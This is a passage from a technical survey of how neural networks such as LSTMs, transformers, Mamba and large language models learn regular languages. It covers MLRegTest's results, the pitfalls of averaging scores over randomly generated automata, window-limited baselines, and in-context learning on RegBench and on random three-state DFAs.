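The transformer beats the LSTM when trained on 1,000 strings but loses to it when trained on 10,000 or more. Nothing else in the set-up changed, so the amount of training data alone can reverse a ranking. This makes it more plausible, though not certain, that differences in the amount of data also explain the conflicting results on even pairs.

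The GRU ranks first throughout, with fewer than 15,000 parameters against about 1.1 million for the transformer. Van der Poel and colleagues take this as evidence that better results don't require a bigger network. But the way they tuned the networks weakens the comparison. They chose one group of settings for each architecture, using 32 of the languages and 10,000 training strings, and tried only two learning rates. They settled on 0.01 for the GRU and 0.0001 for the other three architectures. With 1,000 training strings, each network gets only about a thousand updates, which may be too few at the lower rate.

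This may have affected their most striking example, the language of strings with an even number of a's in a 16-symbol alphabet. After training on 1,000 strings, the GRU scored 99.96 per cent on long boundary pairs and the transformer 80.92 per cent, while the LSTM and the simple RNN scored at chance. The LSTM and the simple RNN had both learned parity in experiments by Delétang and colleagues, but from far more strings, with lengths starting at 1. MLRegTest has no training strings shorter than 20, and van der Poel and colleagues suggest that short strings may be especially important for learning to count.

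The transformer has failed on parity elsewhere but scores 80.92 per cent here, where a network can do well without counting many a's. With 16 equally likely symbols, 98 per cent of 25-symbol strings have at most four a's, so the network mostly needs to tell 0, 2 and 4 apart from 1 and 3. The task is easier still with 64 symbols, where a model that answers "odd" whenever a string contains an a would get about 96 per cent of random 25-symbol strings right. This may partly explain why mean accuracy over all languages rises with alphabet size, from 81.2 per cent with 4 symbols to 84.2 with 16 and 85.6 with 64.

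### Difficulty by class

If the logic determined how hard a language is to learn, accuracy would fall from the top of this table to the bottom. These are the class means over all networks, training sizes and test sets:

| Condition | Side by side | Side by side on a tier | Any distance apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the patterns occurs | 86.2 | 83.9 | 81.6 |
| At least one occurs | 85.5 | 83.2 | 81.3 |
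| "And", "or" and "not" | 85.5 | 83.4 | 86.2 |
| First-order logic | 84.2 | 82.9 | 88.4 |

The two mixed classes score 86.6 without a tier and 84.7 with one. The counting classes score lowest, at 77.0 for pure counting and 78.1 for counting combined with another condition.

The first two rows cover the same problems with "yes" and "no" swapped, because MLRegTest makes the data for a complement language by switching the labels of the original. Their means still differ by up to 0.7 points, so differences of that size between other classes could easily be noise.

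Counting stands out clearly, but accuracy otherwise does not follow the order of logical complexity. In the last column, it rises from 81.6 for forbidden patterns to 88.4 for first-order logic. Van der Poel and colleagues suspect that the 30 languages they chose for the star-free class happen to be easy. The strictly piecewise languages score low, which is just as odd because write-once memories are enough for all of them. A possible reason is that random non-members in the training data, as in the example with three or more a's, break the condition so many times that a rough count separates them from the members. The score depends both on what a machine has to remember, which the class determines, and on how often classifying the training strings requires the exact condition.

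The kind of order has a small effect. Classes based on adjacent symbols average 85.1 per cent, and the other groups average between 83.3 and 83.6. The effect is not statistically significant for any of the four architectures alone. The paper's conclusion states that adjacency makes languages harder, but its table and discussion show the opposite.

The size of the automaton predicts accuracy even less well, with a rank correlation of only −0.10, or −0.17 with the largest training sets. The correlation reaches −0.50 for GRUs with 100,000 training strings on short boundary pairs, so size may matter more once a network has learned most of the language. A language with a small automaton can still be hard to learn, as with parity, which needs only two states.

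### The overall mean, and newer models

A single score for the whole benchmark would hide the clearest result. Languages with a tier make up half of the 1,800, and one class alone, the tier languages defined by first-order logic, makes up a sixth. Only 60 languages require counting. A model that guessed on those 60 and was perfect on all others would average 98.3 per cent over the languages, but 93.8 per cent over the 16 classes. The paper's main comparisons give each class equal weight, which makes such a failure easier to see, but averaging over the benchmark's files gives the higher score. Including the 330 complement languages also counts the same data twice.

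At 50 symbols, the long test strings are less than twice as long as the longest training strings. That is too short to show many of the state-tracking failures described earlier, which appear only after hundreds or thousands of updates. Longer boundary pairs would be easy to add because the automata are available.

I know of no results on MLRegTest for linear RNNs or newer transformers. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) cites MLRegTest among practical studies of learning, but is itself theoretical. In the closest newer experiment, Yang and colleagues trained transformers on 125 other languages.

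By the theorem of Sarrof and colleagues, Mamba should be able to express all 1,740 MLRegTest languages that do not require counting and none of the 60 that do, although it might still learn those 60 on strings of up to 50 symbols. MLRegTest could be used to test these predictions.

MLRegTest's classes do not separate the languages on which transformers without position information should generalise to longer strings from those on which they should not. By Yang and colleagues' test, such transformers should generalise on "no a after another a" but not on "no aa side by side". The same test could sort all 1,800 automata, and testing models on the boundary pairs would then check its predictions more strictly than either study has.

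## Averages over randomly generated regular languages

Most of the tests described so far use hand-picked languages, and the scores depend on which languages are chosen. In the experiments by Pert and colleagues, adding six prefix languages moved the LSTM ahead of the simple RNN. An obvious remedy is to generate automata at random and average a model's accuracy over them.

Random generation prevents researchers from favouring an architecture through their choice of tasks, and the sampler can always produce test languages that were not in a model's training data. The average is also precise, since with 1,000 languages and a standard deviation of 20 points between them, its standard error is about 0.6 points. Koechlin and Rotondo (2021), writing about tests for software that processes expressions, note that random generation easily produces test cases of any size. The tester can choose any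 distribution that is fast to sample and reasonably close to real cases. Researchers already test language models this way. The generator in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) lets the user set the number of states, the number of symbols and the average string length, and *ZeroS* (2026) uses RegBench, which draws a new random automaton for each problem.

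A high average over randomly generated regular languages may show that a model can handle regular languages in general, depending on which languages the sampler produces and which strings the test uses.

### Why dense random automata are so simple

Van der Poel and colleagues tried random generation and decided against it for MLRegTest. Their sampler makes nondeterministic automata, in which a state can have several next states for the same symbol, or none. It adds an edge for each symbol and ordered pair of states with probability one half, and makes each state accepting with the same probability. They generated 10,000 automata for each combination of 1 to 20 states and 1 to 10 symbols, two million in all, and checked which of the languages were strictly local. On average, 87.57 per cent were. They concluded that they "cannot in good faith recommend random generation" as a source of test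 languages, at least without careful choice of the parameters. A learning algorithm could seem much better on such a sample than on more varied languages.

The cause becomes clear if we follow the set of states that the automaton could be in. The automaton accepts a string if this set contains an accepting state at the end. With seven states, the set has three or four members on average after one symbol. If it has four, the next symbol reaches any given state unless all four edges to it are missing, which happens once in 16 times, so the new set has 6.6 members on average. Once the set contains all seven states, a state drops out only if all seven edges to it are missing. The probability that a symbol maps the full set to itself is therefore

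$$\left(1-\frac{1}{2^7}\right)^7 \approx 0.95$$

From then on the automaton no longer distinguishes between inputs. If a symbol removes a state, the next one usually puts it back, so whether the automaton accepts a string depends on at most the last few symbols. Such a language is strictly local, because forbidding certain endings is enough to define it (treating the end of the string as a symbol).

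The same calculation explains the pattern in their results. The probability is only 0.67 with three states but above 0.9999 with twenty, so larger automata tend to have simpler languages, whereas a tester would expect increasing the size to make them more complex. Each extra symbol adds another chance of an exception, which is consistent with strictly local languages being less dominant when the alphabet was large relative to the number of states.

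For automata with seven states and eight symbols, van der Poel and colleagues also varied the edge probability and the probability that a state accepts. The share of accepting states made little difference, but sparser automata were much less likely to be strictly local. This fits the same explanation, since at an edge probability of 0.1 a symbol maps the full set of states to itself only 1 per cent of the time. Their study is therefore good evidence against sampling from dense nondeterministic automata, but it provides little evidence about other samplers.

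Random regular expressions can cause a similar problem. The expression (a+b)\* matches every string of a's and b's, so joining it to anything else with "or" gives an expression that also matches every string. Koechlin, Nicaud and Rotondo (2019), in *Uniform Random Expressions Lack Expressivity*, prove that such patterns are so common in uniformly random expressions that the expected size after simplification stays below a constant, however long the original was. It is less certain that this distorts averages. *On the Uniform Distribution of Regular Expressions* (2021) agrees that a sampler uniform over expressions need not be uniform over languages, but points out that averages over expressions and over languages need not differ as a result.

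### Symbols as random functions

A deterministic automaton is always in exactly one state, so it avoids the problem of the full set. In the standard random DFA, each entry of the transition table is chosen independently and uniformly from the n states, so each symbol acts on the states as a random function. *Diameter and Stationary Distribution of Random r-out Digraphs* (Addario-Berry, Balle and Perarnau, 2015) uses this model.

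A random function usually maps some different states to the same state. Two runs in different states reach the same state at the next symbol with probability 1/n, and they then stay in step because they read the same symbols. If a stretch of input sends all n states to the same state, the symbols before it cannot affect the answer.

One can estimate how long this takes. When m different states are left, they form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the next merger takes about 2n/(m(m − 1)) symbols. Adding up the waits from m = 2 upwards gives

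$$2n\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac16+\tfrac1{12}+\cdots\right)=2n$$

Half of this is the wait for the last two states to merge. *Iterating Random Functions on a Finite Set* (Goh, Hitczenko and Schmutz, 2018) derives the full distribution, which has a long tail. About 39 per cent of random strings have not merged all the states after 2n symbols, and about 2 per cent have not after 5n.

These figures assume a fresh random function at every step, whereas an automaton reuses the same few functions, one per symbol. Cheng (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word*, shows that this reuse hardly matters for pairs of states. In a random table with two symbols, the share of strings of length cn that keep two given states apart tends to $e^{-c}$ as n grows, the same limit as with fresh functions, and a pair takes about n symbols to merge on average. Some tables never merge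 all their states, but the share of such tables shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Random strings are therefore an easy test for these machines. A program that has the transition table but reads only the last $w$ symbols, starting from an arbitrary state, ends in the right state with probability about $1-e^{-w/n}$. With $n = 10$ states and a window of 50 symbols, that is 99.3 per cent, whether the string has 500 symbols or 500,000.

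### Symbols as random permutations

If each symbol instead acts as a random permutation of the states, no two states ever merge. Someone who sees only a window of recent symbols, however long, therefore cannot rule out any of the n states without knowing the state before the window.

These machines are also close to the hardest finite automata. John Dixon proved in 1969 that two random permutations of n objects generate either all permutations or all the even ones with a probability that tends to 1 as n grows. (They generate only the even ones about a quarter of the time, when both permutations are even.) The most common exception is that both permutations leave the same object in place, which has a probability of about 1/n. Every such machine with four states or fewer is soluble, but as the number of states grows beyond four, non-soluble machines soon make up nearly the whole sample. Averaging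 over these larger machines mostly repeats the permutation-composition test with different starting permutations.

| Sampler | Symbols until all n states merge | Typical machine |
|---|---|---|
| Dense nondeterministic automata | no merging, but a few symbols usually fill the set of possible states | strictly local |
| Random functions | about 2n | contains counters, but few random strings depend on them for long |
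| Random permutations | never | non-soluble, for large enough n |

Chapuy and Perarnau (2026), in *Composition of random functions and word reconstruction*, describe a family of distributions that connects the last two rows. Each function f has weight $x^{c(f)}$, where c(f) is the number of states on a cycle of f. At x = 1 all functions are equally likely, and as x grows the distribution approaches random permutations. As x approaches 0, only functions with a single cyclic state remain, and applying one of these repeatedly sends every state to that one. They propose the family for mathematical study, but a benchmark could use x to control how long its machines retain information.

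### A "random state machine" from 2025

It is not always obvious from a description which kind of machine a sampler makes. Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025), in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested models on a task they call a random state machine. A machine with m states also has m input symbols, and for each state they draw a random permutation that lists the next states for the m symbols. This is their example with six states:

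| State | Symbol 0 | Symbol 1 | Symbol 2 | Symbol 3 | Symbol 4 | Symbol 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Each row of the table is a permutation, so every number occurs in it once. A symbol's column shows where that symbol sends each state, and the columns contain repeats. For example, symbol 1 sends four of the six states to 0. Because the entries in a column come from independent rows, each symbol acts as a random function, and the machine's states merge even though its rows are permutations.

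The example can therefore serve as a small check on the 2n estimate, which is 12 here. The string 1, 2, 1 merges all six states. The first symbol leaves only 0, 1 and 4 as possible states, the second maps these to 4, 0 and 3, and the third sends all three to 0. No shorter string does this, and random strings usually take longer. Calculated over every set of states that can arise, the average is about 11 random symbols to merge all six states and 6.6 to merge a pair. With a new random function on six states for each symbol read, the averages would be 9.7 and 6. Reusing the same functions slows the merging slightly, but the estimate is about right even for a machine this small.

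A reset word is a string that merges all of an automaton's states. The length of the shortest one is a poor guide to how many random symbols are needed to merge them. *Synchronizing Automata* (Szykuła, 2026) reports that a random two-symbol automaton with n states almost always has a reset word of length at most order √n log n, while a random string needs on the order of n symbols.

Ebrahimi and Memisevic trained models on sequences of 2 to 10 inputs and tested them on sequences of 500. The first input sets the starting state, so the training sequences contain at most nine transitions. The table gives the models' scores at length 500, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model with 2 × 2 blocks is a linear RNN with no added input term b, whose transition matrix consists of those blocks. The last row, which is not from the paper, gives the expected score of a program that is given the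 transition table but reads only the last nine symbols, $1-(1-1/m)^9$.

| | 2 states | 3 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition: Mamba, one layer | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Modular addition: 2 × 2 blocks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random machine: Mamba, one layer | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Random machine: 2 × 2 blocks | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
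| Random machine: LSTM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Random machine: last nine symbols | 0 or 1 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

In modular addition, every symbol permutes the states. Mamba does no better than guessing on it at any size, while the block model is perfect. On random machines with three or more states, Mamba does better than the block model. Which model has the higher average therefore depends on the kind of machine being averaged over.

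A program with a nine-symbol window would be expected to match Mamba's score of 0.87 with five states when generalising from 10 inputs to 500. Mamba may do more than such a program, but this score is no evidence that it does. The LSTM's perfect score with ten states is better evidence of doing more, because the window program would score only 0.61.

Oddly, Mamba fails on the smallest machine, which has two states, but nearly solves the next smallest. A two-state machine has only four possible transition tables. In two of them the rows are equal, so the next state depends only on the latest symbol. In the other two the rows differ, and the machine computes parity (possibly with the roles of 0 and 1 swapped). Mamba's failure, together with the block model's perfect score, strongly suggests that the experiment drew a parity machine. With the other kind of table, Mamba would probably have scored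 close to 1. Its average over all four tables would be about 0.5, which is far from its score on any one of them.

### Hard machines on easy strings

The parity machine is hard for Mamba on nearly every string. Most random machines with more states also contain structure that is hard in theory, but random strings seldom test it for long. In the six-state example, reading symbol 2 repeatedly takes the machine from state 0 to 4, 3, 1 and back to 0. On a string of 2s it therefore counts modulo 4 indefinitely, so its language is not star-free unless the choice of accepting states makes these four states equivalent. If the language is not star-free, the theorem of Sarrof and colleagues implies that Mamba cannot recognise it at every length. On random strings, though, the count lasts only about 11 symbols on average.

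Cycles like this are common in random machines. Chapuy and Perarnau prove that in a large random table, the number of cycles of length j for a given string is approximately Poisson with mean 1/j, as in a random permutation, provided the string is not a repetition of a shorter one. A single symbol therefore has at least one cycle of length 2 to 10 in about 85 per cent of large random tables. One such cycle puts a machine outside the aperiodic level if its accepting states distinguish the positions on the cycle. Sorting random DFAs by algebraic level would therefore make the sample look harder than it is, because a short window is enough on most random strings.

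Even a machine at the hardest level can be easy in this sense. One example is the fan with five settings, where one button steps through the settings and another swaps two of them, with a reset switch added. Its transition monoid contains all permutations of five objects, so its word problem is complete for NC¹. But if the three controls are equally likely, the last ten symbols include a reset, and so determine the setting, in all but 1.7 per cent of long random strings. For the last twenty symbols, the exception falls to 0.03 per cent.

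Learning theory has a similar gap between typical and worst cases. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every small DFA from labelled strings. Attias, Reyzin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions*, prove corresponding results for short regular expressions. Under one of their assumptions, this holds even when all strings of a given length are equally likely. When the strings may come from any distribution, it is enough to use expressions such as

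`1(0+1)01 + (0+1)01(0+1)`

This matches the four-bit strings that start with 1 and end in 01, and those with 01 in the middle. Longer expressions of this form are hard to learn, yet each defines a finite language and is therefore strictly local. A benchmark containing only languages that are simple by the algebraic or logical measure could in principle still include very hard learning problems, though random sampling would be unlikely to include them.

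Attias and colleagues also stress that the choice of size measure for a language matters. Converting a regular expression to a DFA, or a DFA to a regular expression, can increase its size exponentially. A learner that can query whether strings of its choice are in the language can learn any DFA in time polynomial in the number of states, but under their assumptions it cannot learn every regular expression in time polynomial in its length. "Random languages of size 20" could therefore refer to very different collections, depending on whether size means the number of states or the length of the expression.

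The theory is more encouraging for random DFAs, though the proof of one well-known claim has a gap. *Random DFAs are Efficiently PAC Learnable* (Kontorovich, 2009) claims an efficient learner, under any distribution of strings, for machines with arbitrary transitions whose accepting states are chosen by coin flips. The algorithm draws random automata until one agrees with the labels noticeably more or less than half the time. It then gives more weight to the strings that this automaton gets wrong, and repeats. The proof that a suitable automaton soon turns up assumes that the weights were fixed before the coin flips, but the algorithm adjusts the weights using the labels, which depend on those flips. Addario-Berry and colleagues cite evidence from Dana Angluin and others that, when strings can come from any distribution, random DFAs are hard to learn from statistical queries, which return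 only averages over the examples.

Cheng proved that efficient learning is possible when the strings are uniformly random. The learner sees strings of one length, each labelled accept or reject, and predicts the labels of new strings of the same length. The algorithm takes polynomial time and works for any start state and any set of accepting states, on all but a vanishing share of random two-symbol transition tables. The result is theoretical rather than practical, because in one version the number of examples grows as n to the power 573,722.

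Cheng also tested the method's reconstruction step on 61 small random machines, supplying the statistics that a learner would have to estimate. With long enough windows, it recovered 58 of them. The other three were the only ones without a reset word. In one of these, the two symbols eventually act as "do nothing" and "swap two states", so the machine computes parity in the long run. A model that guessed on this machine and was perfect on the other 60 would lose 0.8 percentage points of average accuracy.

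### Repairing the average

Researchers can answer much of this criticism without going back to hand-picked languages by sorting the random sample into classes and reporting each class separately. The algorithms that checked MLRegTest's classes accept any automaton, so they can also classify random ones. Separate scores would reveal a failure on a small class, which a mean can hide, as with MLRegTest's 60 counting languages. If a class is too rare, researchers can keep sampling until they have enough examples, or change the sampler's settings, as Yang and colleagues did for their 125 languages.

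Languages should be sorted by the number of states in their smallest equivalent automaton, not the number requested from the sampler. Addario-Berry and colleagues cite a result implying that a long run in a large random two-symbol machine nearly always ends up in a component with about 80 per cent of the states. The machine therefore effectively has fewer states than requested, and merging equivalent states may reduce the number further.

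The spread of the scores is as important as their mean. A histogram of Mamba's scores on the two-state machines would have two peaks, one near chance and one near perfect, and a reader would ask how the machines in the two groups differ. The lowest scores deserve particular attention because they may come from a rare class, such as machines that never merge their states.

A window-limited baseline accounts for easy strings. The tester runs the true automaton on only the last w symbols of each string, for several values of w, and reports the results next to the model's. This takes almost no extra work, since the tester already has the automaton. If the model was trained on strings of length L, its score on longer strings is evidence of length generalisation only to the extent that it exceeds the baseline with w = L.

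Better test strings can make the gap larger. MLRegTest's boundary pairs expose slightly wrong rules, but on machines with random functions they do little to test long memory. If two strings differ k symbols before the end, the states they lead to in an n-state machine still differ with probability at most about $e^{-k/n}$. For ten states, almost all boundary pairs would therefore differ somewhere in the last 50 symbols.

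To test memory, one needs strings that keep two states apart. Random search is hopeless for long ones: with ten states, only about one random string of 100 symbols in 22,000 keeps a given pair apart. But one can count them with the kind of recursion that the FLaRe sampler uses. Let $N_i(p,q)$ be the number of strings of length i that take states p and q to two states with different answers. Then

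$$N_i(p,q)=\sum_a N_{i-1}(pa,\,qa)$$

where pa is the state that symbol a leads to from p, and $N_0(p,q)$ is 1 if exactly one of p and q is accepting and 0 otherwise. If two states have merged, every later term is 0. The generator starts with a pair and chooses each symbol a with probability $N_{i-1}(pa,qa)/N_i(p,q)$. It then puts two different prefixes of equal length in front of the result, one leading to p and the other to q. The two strings have the same last i symbols but opposite answers, so any model that uses only those symbols gets exactly half of them right.

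Some machines have no such strings beyond a certain length, which is itself useful to know, because on those machines no test can reveal whether a model retains information for longer. In others, repeating one symbol is enough. The probability that repetitions of a single random function merge all n states is exactly 1/n, so for a given symbol of a ten-state machine, nine tables in ten keep at least two states apart for ever. (The accepting states must still distinguish them.)

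All these fixes reintroduce some human choice, since someone must decide which classes to report, how to weight them, and how many strings should require long memory. That weakens the claim that a random benchmark avoids hand-picking, but the choice of edge probabilities or random functions already affected which languages were sampled, in a less visible way. Reporting separate scores at least lets readers apply other weights.

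### What a mean score is evidence for

An unsorted average is a good estimate of how accurate a model will be on another machine from the same sampler, with strings from the same distribution. If two models are given the same machines and strings, the difference between their averages is also meaningful for that population. This is useful to people who expect such inputs, but few do, and the reversal between Mamba and the block model shows how little the result may carry over to other machines.

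Whether an average score measures length generalisation depends on how long different states stay distinct as the machine reads a test string. A near-perfect score on long random strings from permutation machines is strong evidence of state tracking, because ignoring a single symbol, however far back, can change the answer. A model may reach the same score on random-function machines using only a window of the last few times n symbols, and on dense nondeterministic automata using only the last two or three symbols or none at all.

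Low averages can be easier to interpret than high ones. At length 500, Mamba scored 0.31 on random machines with ten states, where the nine-symbol window would be expected to score 0.61. Mamba scored only 0.55 even at the training lengths, so it had not fully learned the transitions, and long inputs alone can't explain the lower score.

An average over a sample of regular languages, however large, does not support the claim that a model can recognise every regular language. If parity, or a machine close to it, makes up one sixtieth of the sample, failing on it may lower the average by less than a percentage point, but that failure is enough to refute the claim.

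## Random languages learned from examples in the prompt

In nearly all the experiments so far, a network learned a language during training and was then tested on new strings from it. In RegBench, each prompt instead contains example strings from a new random language, and the model has to infer the language's rules from them. Researchers call this in-context learning.

In *In-Context Language Learning* (2024), Akyürek, Wang and colleagues built the benchmark from random automata with 4 to 12 states and 4 to 18 symbols. Each state has one to four legal symbols, each leading to a different state. The generator produces a string by walking through the automaton, choosing among the legal symbols with equal probability. A prompt contains 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, each 1 to 50 symbols long, and the test automata never occur in training.

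The model predicts the next symbol at every position. Its accuracy is the share of the N positions at which its most probable symbol $\hat x_t$ is legal:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,t : \hat x_t \text{ is legal after } x_1 \dots x_{t-1}\,\}$$

This measure is lenient, because a model can get a perfect score by predicting just one legal symbol in each state. If c and d are equally likely and the model puts all its probability on c, it still scores perfectly. A second measure, total variation distance, penalises this. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities, which is 0.5 here and 0 for a perfect prediction. Both measures average over the whole prompt, including the first string, where there is not yet enough information to infer the rules.

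Akyürek and colleagues trained ten architectures on up to 40,000 prompts. Transformers did best on both measures, ahead of LSTMs, Mamba and several other linear models. Most of the other models did worse than a simple counting program unless they had a very large amount of training data.

### Predicting legal symbols from counts

The counting program is an n-gram model. It takes the last few symbols, finds their earlier occurrences in the prompt, and counts what came next. Here is a small automaton of the RegBench kind, which starts in state 1:

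| State | Legal symbols |
|---|---|
| 1 | a (to state 2), b (to state 3) |
| 2 | c (to state 1), d (to state 3) |
| 3 | a (to state 4) |
| 4 | e (to state 1) |

Suppose the prompt contains the strings `acacbae`, `acadae` and `acac`, and the next string begins with `ba`. The program has no access to the table above. In the prompt, `a` is followed by `c` five times, by `e` twice and by `d` once, so counts based on the last symbol alone predict `c`, which is illegal here. The pair `ba` has occurred once, followed by `e`, so counts based on the last two symbols predict `e`, the only legal symbol.

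The program got this right without tracking states. The last two symbols always determine which symbols are legal next, because an a leads to state 4 if the symbol before it was b or d, and to state 2 otherwise.

Akyürek and colleagues found attention heads that do much the same. In a transformer with eight layers and one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 attend to the previous symbol, which gives each position information about the symbols just before it. The head in layer 5 then attends to the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the latest pair of symbols. This n-gram head did not favour positions where the automaton had been in the same state, although one would expect it to if the network had inferred the automaton.

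A 12-layer transformer's predictions were also closer to those of a 3-gram model, which predicts each symbol from the previous two, than to the true probabilities. Over the first 100 symbols of the test prompts, their average distance was 0.21 from the 3-gram model's predictions, 0.31 from those of an algorithm that fits an automaton to the prompt, and 0.36 from the true probabilities. There is some evidence that the transformer does track state. A small network trained on its activations could often tell whether two positions shared a state, and did so better than networks trained on the activations of other architectures. But recent symbols reveal much about the state, so the small network may have relied on information about those symbols.

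A rough calculation suggests that the last few symbols usually reveal a RegBench automaton's current state to someone who knows the automaton. An average automaton has 8 states, 11 symbols and 2.5 legal symbols per state, so a symbol that is legal in one state has about a 23 per cent chance of being legal in any other given state. Of the seven wrong candidates for the current state, about 1.6 remain after one symbol, 0.4 after two and 0.1 after three. With an alphabet of only four symbols, 1.7 would remain after three. On most RegBench prompts, a model therefore has little need to remember a state for long.

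To test whether n-gram heads cause the transformer's advantage, Akyürek and colleagues built them into two linear RNNs, GLA and RetNet. The added layers attend to whatever followed earlier occurrences of the last one, two or three symbols. All the models in this table trained on 2,500 prompts:

| Model | Accuracy | Distance from true probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GLA | 0.526 | 0.624 |
| GLA, matching one symbol | 0.819 | 0.302 |
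| GLA, matching one and two | 0.929 | 0.211 |
| GLA, matching one, two and three | 0.946 | 0.207 |
| RetNet | 0.800 | 0.392 |
| RetNet, matching one, two and three | 0.940 | 0.217 |
| Transformer | 0.926 | 0.203 |

This is stronger evidence than the attention patterns, because adding the suspected mechanism removed nearly all of the gap. The layers also helped with ordinary text, lowering the transformer's perplexity from 16.96 to 15.82 in models with 340 million parameters.

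### Why the ranking is the reverse of that on word problems

In Santoni's comparison on permutations of five objects, an LSTM was nearly perfect and a transformer did about as well as guessing. On RegBench, however, the transformer is ahead and the LSTM is among the weaker models.

In a word problem the rules never change, so training can store them in the weights. The hard part is applying them hundreds of times without error, because one wrong update makes every later state wrong. Counting doesn't help, because recent symbols alone don't reveal the state.

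The hard part of RegBench is finding the rules and keeping them available. A mistake about the state seldom matters for long, because the next few symbols correct it. A transformer can use attention to look up an earlier occurrence of a pair such as ba, whereas a recurrent network must store what followed every pair, because any pair might come up again.

A linear RNN with a matrix as its state can store such a table in principle. Let the key $k_i$ represent the latest symbols and the value $v_i$ the symbol that followed, and choose the matrix M that minimises

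$$\sum_i \lVert v_i - M k_i \rVert^2$$

If different contexts have keys at right angles, $Mk$ is the average of all values seen with the key k. With one-hot values, which have a 1 for the symbol that occurred and 0 elsewhere, that average is the list of observed frequencies. For a in the example, it gives 5/8 for c, 1/8 for d and 2/8 for e. DeltaNet takes only one step towards the minimum at each symbol, so its stored value depends more on recent occurrences. MesaNet, a newer linear model, solves the fitting problem at every symbol.

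*MesaNet* (2025) reports that its model matches transformers on RegBench and beats the other recurrent models tested. Better frequency estimates would explain this, but the paper's result does not establish them as the cause. Since a fixed-size state can hold enough information for prompts of about 400 symbols, the 2024 ranking does not hold for all recurrent models.

Results from 2026 narrow the gap further in some settings. The linear attention model in *ZeroS*, which can subtract earlier values as well as add them, beats the recurrent models GLA, RetNet and RWKV. In *Switching Linear Attention*, Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) split the state into several memories and use prediction errors to help choose which one to update, which makes the recurrence nonlinear. With 1,000 training automata, a version of their model beats the transformer, but an existing linear model with several memories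 does too, so the nonlinearity isn't necessary for this. With more training automata, the transformer does best again.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary transformer with one that gains layers during training and one that applies the same two layers repeatedly. All three run twelve layers per pass. The grown and looped models predict new languages better than the ordinary one. Their advantage appears after about 15 symbols of the first string in a prompt and is largest around the fourth string.

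### A benchmark without a scale of difficulty

Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues criticised RegBench in *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (January 2026) for not quantifying how complex its grammars are. RegBench also has no irrelevant symbols between the relevant ones, so it does not test whether a model can ignore distractions.

For complexity they use topological entropy, the rate at which the number of legal strings grows with length. To compute it, write a 1 for each pair of states with a transition from the first to the second and a 0 for every other pair, then take the logarithm of the largest real eigenvalue λ of this matrix. For the four-state automaton above, λ satisfies

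$$\lambda^4 = \lambda^2 + \lambda + 1, \qquad \lambda \approx 1.47$$

Each extra symbol multiplies the number of legal strings by about 1.47, compared with 5 if all five symbols were always legal. The entropy is log 1.47, or 0.38 with natural logarithms.

The rate at which the number of legal strings grows with length would be useful to report for every RegBench automaton, but it measures the variety of strings rather than the difficulty of tracking state. If exactly k symbols are legal in every state, the number of strings grows by a factor of k with each added symbol, whether the automaton has one state or the 120 states of S5.

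Bouhadjar and colleagues' own benchmark, SelectivBench, inserts gaps that break the grammar's rules, and the model must identify the hidden state behind an ambiguous symbol. Each model is trained and tested on the same grammar, so it has no new language to infer. They found that a transition matrix that mixes the entries of the state, as DeltaNet's does, was unnecessary for ignoring distractions but critical for generalising beyond the training length. This agrees with the results on permutations. Softmax attention did best on tasks that needed a lot of memory.

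### Three-state languages and ready-made language models

RegBench trains models specifically for its task. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) instead tests existing language models on random automata with three states and three symbols, of which there are 78,786 by the paper's count.

In the completion task, the prompt contains 30 accepted strings of length 10 and a new prefix of length 5. The model must add one to five symbols so that the automaton accepts the result. In the labelling task, the prompt contains one string of 30 symbols. Each of the first 29 symbols is followed by a 1 if the automaton accepts the string up to that point and a 0 if it does not, and the model must supply the last label. For the language of strings with an even number of a's, a labelling prompt might start `a0b0c0a1`.

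The exhaustive search in the table tries every three-state automaton, keeps those that fit the examples, and takes a vote. Scores are percentages:

| Method | Completion | Labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Random string, or always the same label | 53.3 | 68.9 |
| Most common ending | 84.7 | – |
| 2-gram | 83.3 | 74.5 |
| 4-gram | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| 6-gram | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| Exhaustive search | 100.0 | 96.4 |
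| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, basic prompt | 82.8 | 86.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, basic prompt | 73.5 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5, basic prompt | 77.9 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5, told the structure | 87.5 | 96.7 |

With a basic prompt, Claude has the highest completion score among the language models, and Qwen has the highest labelling score. Each score is lower than the 4-gram program's on the same task. Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models do worse than "even very primitive forms of learning".

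The last row weakens that conclusion. The basic prompts don't mention automata. Gupta and colleagues also tried one prompt stating that a three-state DFA had produced the labels, and another describing a house whose rooms have red or green walls and three portals to other rooms. With either description, GPT-5 did about as well at labelling as the exhaustive search. It could evidently infer the automaton once the prompt described the kind of rule to look for, which is built into the counting programs and the search. On completion, the house description helped but the DFA description did not, and even the better score is below the 4-gram's. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

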